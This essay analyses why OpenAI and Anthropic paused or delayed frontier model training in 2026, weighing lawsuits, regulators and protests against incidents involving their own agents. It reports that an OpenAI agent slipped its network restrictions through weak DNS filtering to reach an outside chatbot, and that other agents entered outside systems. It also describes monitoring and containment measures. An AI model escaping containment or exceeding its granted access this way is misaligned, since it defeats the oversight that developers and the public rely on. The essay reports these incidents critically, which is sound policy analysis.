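They are also expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the models it monitors. For $1 billion of such computing, monitoring would cost $200 million, more than twice the $88 million that California might win over the hostile actions in the attack. Avoiding that penalty would not by itself justify the expense, but avoiding an injunction or a much worse accident could.

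### The September pause and the end of internet access

On September 20, an OpenAI agent working on an information-search task got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot outside the company by exploiting weak filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. In July, OpenAI had taken days to discover what its agents were doing, so monitoring had improved a great deal by September, although containment failed again.

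OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its newest models. It abandoned the training run involved and planned to start a new one with more work on alignment, meaning how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* called this the company's second pause in three months.

California's subpoena came ten days after this escape, so it cannot have caused the pause. The EU's first requests had come earlier, but the escape itself is probably enough to explain why the company stopped training soon afterward.

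Staff and public opinion may have made OpenAI more willing to stop. On September 11, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that chief executive Sam Altman had discussed a voluntary pause with rival developers at a staff meeting. The discussion followed resignations, warnings from former researchers and disclosures about escaped agents. OpenAI was also short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A training pause could have freed some capacity for customers, but abandoning a run wastes the computing already used for it. The agents' escape explains the timing better than the computing shortage does.

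On October 23, OpenAI turned a temporary precaution into a general rule by announcing that it would no longer let frontier models use the live internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). Campbell links the decision to the series of incidents, but outside pressure is a more plausible contributor here than it was in August. By the time of the October decision, California had subpoenaed OpenAI, the FTC had demanded documents, and EU officials had asked whether developers ran their models in environments the models could not escape. The ban would be a good answer to that question, but it would also have been a sensible response to two escapes if nobody had asked, and OpenAI's public statements do not show which consideration mattered more. The White House Accord also preceded the ban, but the commitments that companies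 have since agreed to carry out concern safety teams and auditors, not internet access.

### OpenAI's November framework

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* appeared on November 18, two days after California sued, and sets out protections for research, internal use and public release. The 日本時事新聞 report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) summarises the research rules: models train without an internet connection, a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

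The suit cannot have started this work. OpenAI promised on August 18 to revise its Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards throughout training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, two days before California's subpoena, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said it was already working on a framework for these practices.

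The suit could have affected when OpenAI published the framework and how much it disclosed, because a detailed public account of its new safeguards could help its lawyers argue against an injunction. Drafts and internal messages could show whether the lawyers asked for such an account, but these are not public.

Expected legislation may also have had an influence. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October, urged governments to act quickly and adopt consistent rules for frontier developers. A company that publishes its own methods first may hope that lawmakers will copy them. But OpenAI based its case for stronger standards on what it learned from the Hugging Face attack, and it separately promised to develop voluntary industry standards "with or without government support". Its framework would have served all these purposes, so its publication is weak evidence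 for any one of them.

### Anthropic's delay and release pause

Anthropic moved the start of its next model's main training run from November to January to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It could extend the delay if it is not satisfied by then. Nolan reported that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees, including several senior leaders, from its model-building teams to safety and security work.

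Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted Anthropic to delay training its latest AI model and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He had already argued for slowing down in September, more than two months before the delay, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, an explanation that doesn't involve outside pressure.

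The incidents probably still contributed. After Anthropic found that its models had entered outside systems, it moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, froze the settings of some training environments and paused non-essential training, according to 北京商报. Those measures are easier to trace to the incidents than the November delay is.

Anthropic's reputation among safety researchers is the most plausible rival explanation for the delay. Nolan reported that several prominent researchers had broken with the company in recent months, some because they thought it was pushing the industry towards AI that builds its own successors. Days before Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. More than 100 people then protested outside its headquarters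 on the first day of trading. Anthropic recruits people who worry about AI, so it has reason to answer such criticism. But the training run was due to start in November, and Anthropic does not appear to have said when it decided to postpone it, so the protest may have come too late to influence the decision.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) connects Anthropic's measures to legislation by describing them under the heading "Voluntary Actions Taken by Anthropic Towards These Principles". The principles are Amodei's proposals for a law. He wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. The midterm results had made such a law more likely. Anthropic may therefore be preparing for rules it expects, or trying to persuade lawmakers to impose them on its competitors, and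 neither motive comes from litigation, insurers, investors or foreign regulators.

There is little evidence that any of the four substitutes caused the delay. EU officials had asked developers how they prevent the theft of models, a concern that overlaps with one purpose of the delay. Four advocacy groups had also sued Anthropic and other developers over escaped agents earlier in November. Nolan, Ortutay and Rojas do not report either as one of Amodei's reasons. No insurer is publicly known to have asked for the delay. Investors had just bought about $81 billion of shares in Anthropic's public offering, which made a delay easier to afford but does not show that they demanded one.

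Anthropic paused general release because it wants its safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The government's export controls are another possible cause. In June, they forced the company to withdraw Fable 5 from the public, and managers who remembered this might prefer to hold back a powerful model rather than release it and then have to withdraw it. Nothing public appears to connect the export controls to the pause, so this is a guess. Pressure from customers is a less likely cause, because the pause denies most of them Anthropic's best models.

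### What a comparison of the companies suggests

California sued OpenAI over containment but did not sue Anthropic. Both companies moved to strengthen containment and paused some of their training, so a state lawsuit was evidently not necessary. Google, Meta and xAI face the same American tort law and, where they sell their models in Europe, the same AI Act, but they do not appear to have announced comparable pauses. Only the two companies that paused training had disclosed break-ins by their own agents, which is what one would expect if incidents mattered more than legal exposure.

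This comparison is weak because it covers only five companies. Google, Meta or xAI might have changed their practices without announcing it, or might have had no model that seemed dangerous enough to pause. OpenAI and Anthropic may also have influenced each other. Altman publicly supported Amodei's September call to slow down, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI now wants to pace development as well. Each company could slow down more comfortably if it expected the other to do the same.

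Developers have also left themselves room to do less, even as outside pressure has grown. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI added this provision after the first lawsuit over a chatbot-linked death and while experts were drafting the EU's code. Anthropic's 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period that Amodei thinks the law might require.

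The lawsuits and regulators' inquiries may themselves produce better evidence. If California's suit reaches discovery, OpenAI may have to hand over the messages in which managers debated the pauses. If a manager warned in one of them that an attorney general would ask about internet access, that would be much stronger evidence of outside influence than the order of two announcements. The EU may already have some of this information in the companies' replies, but those are confidential.
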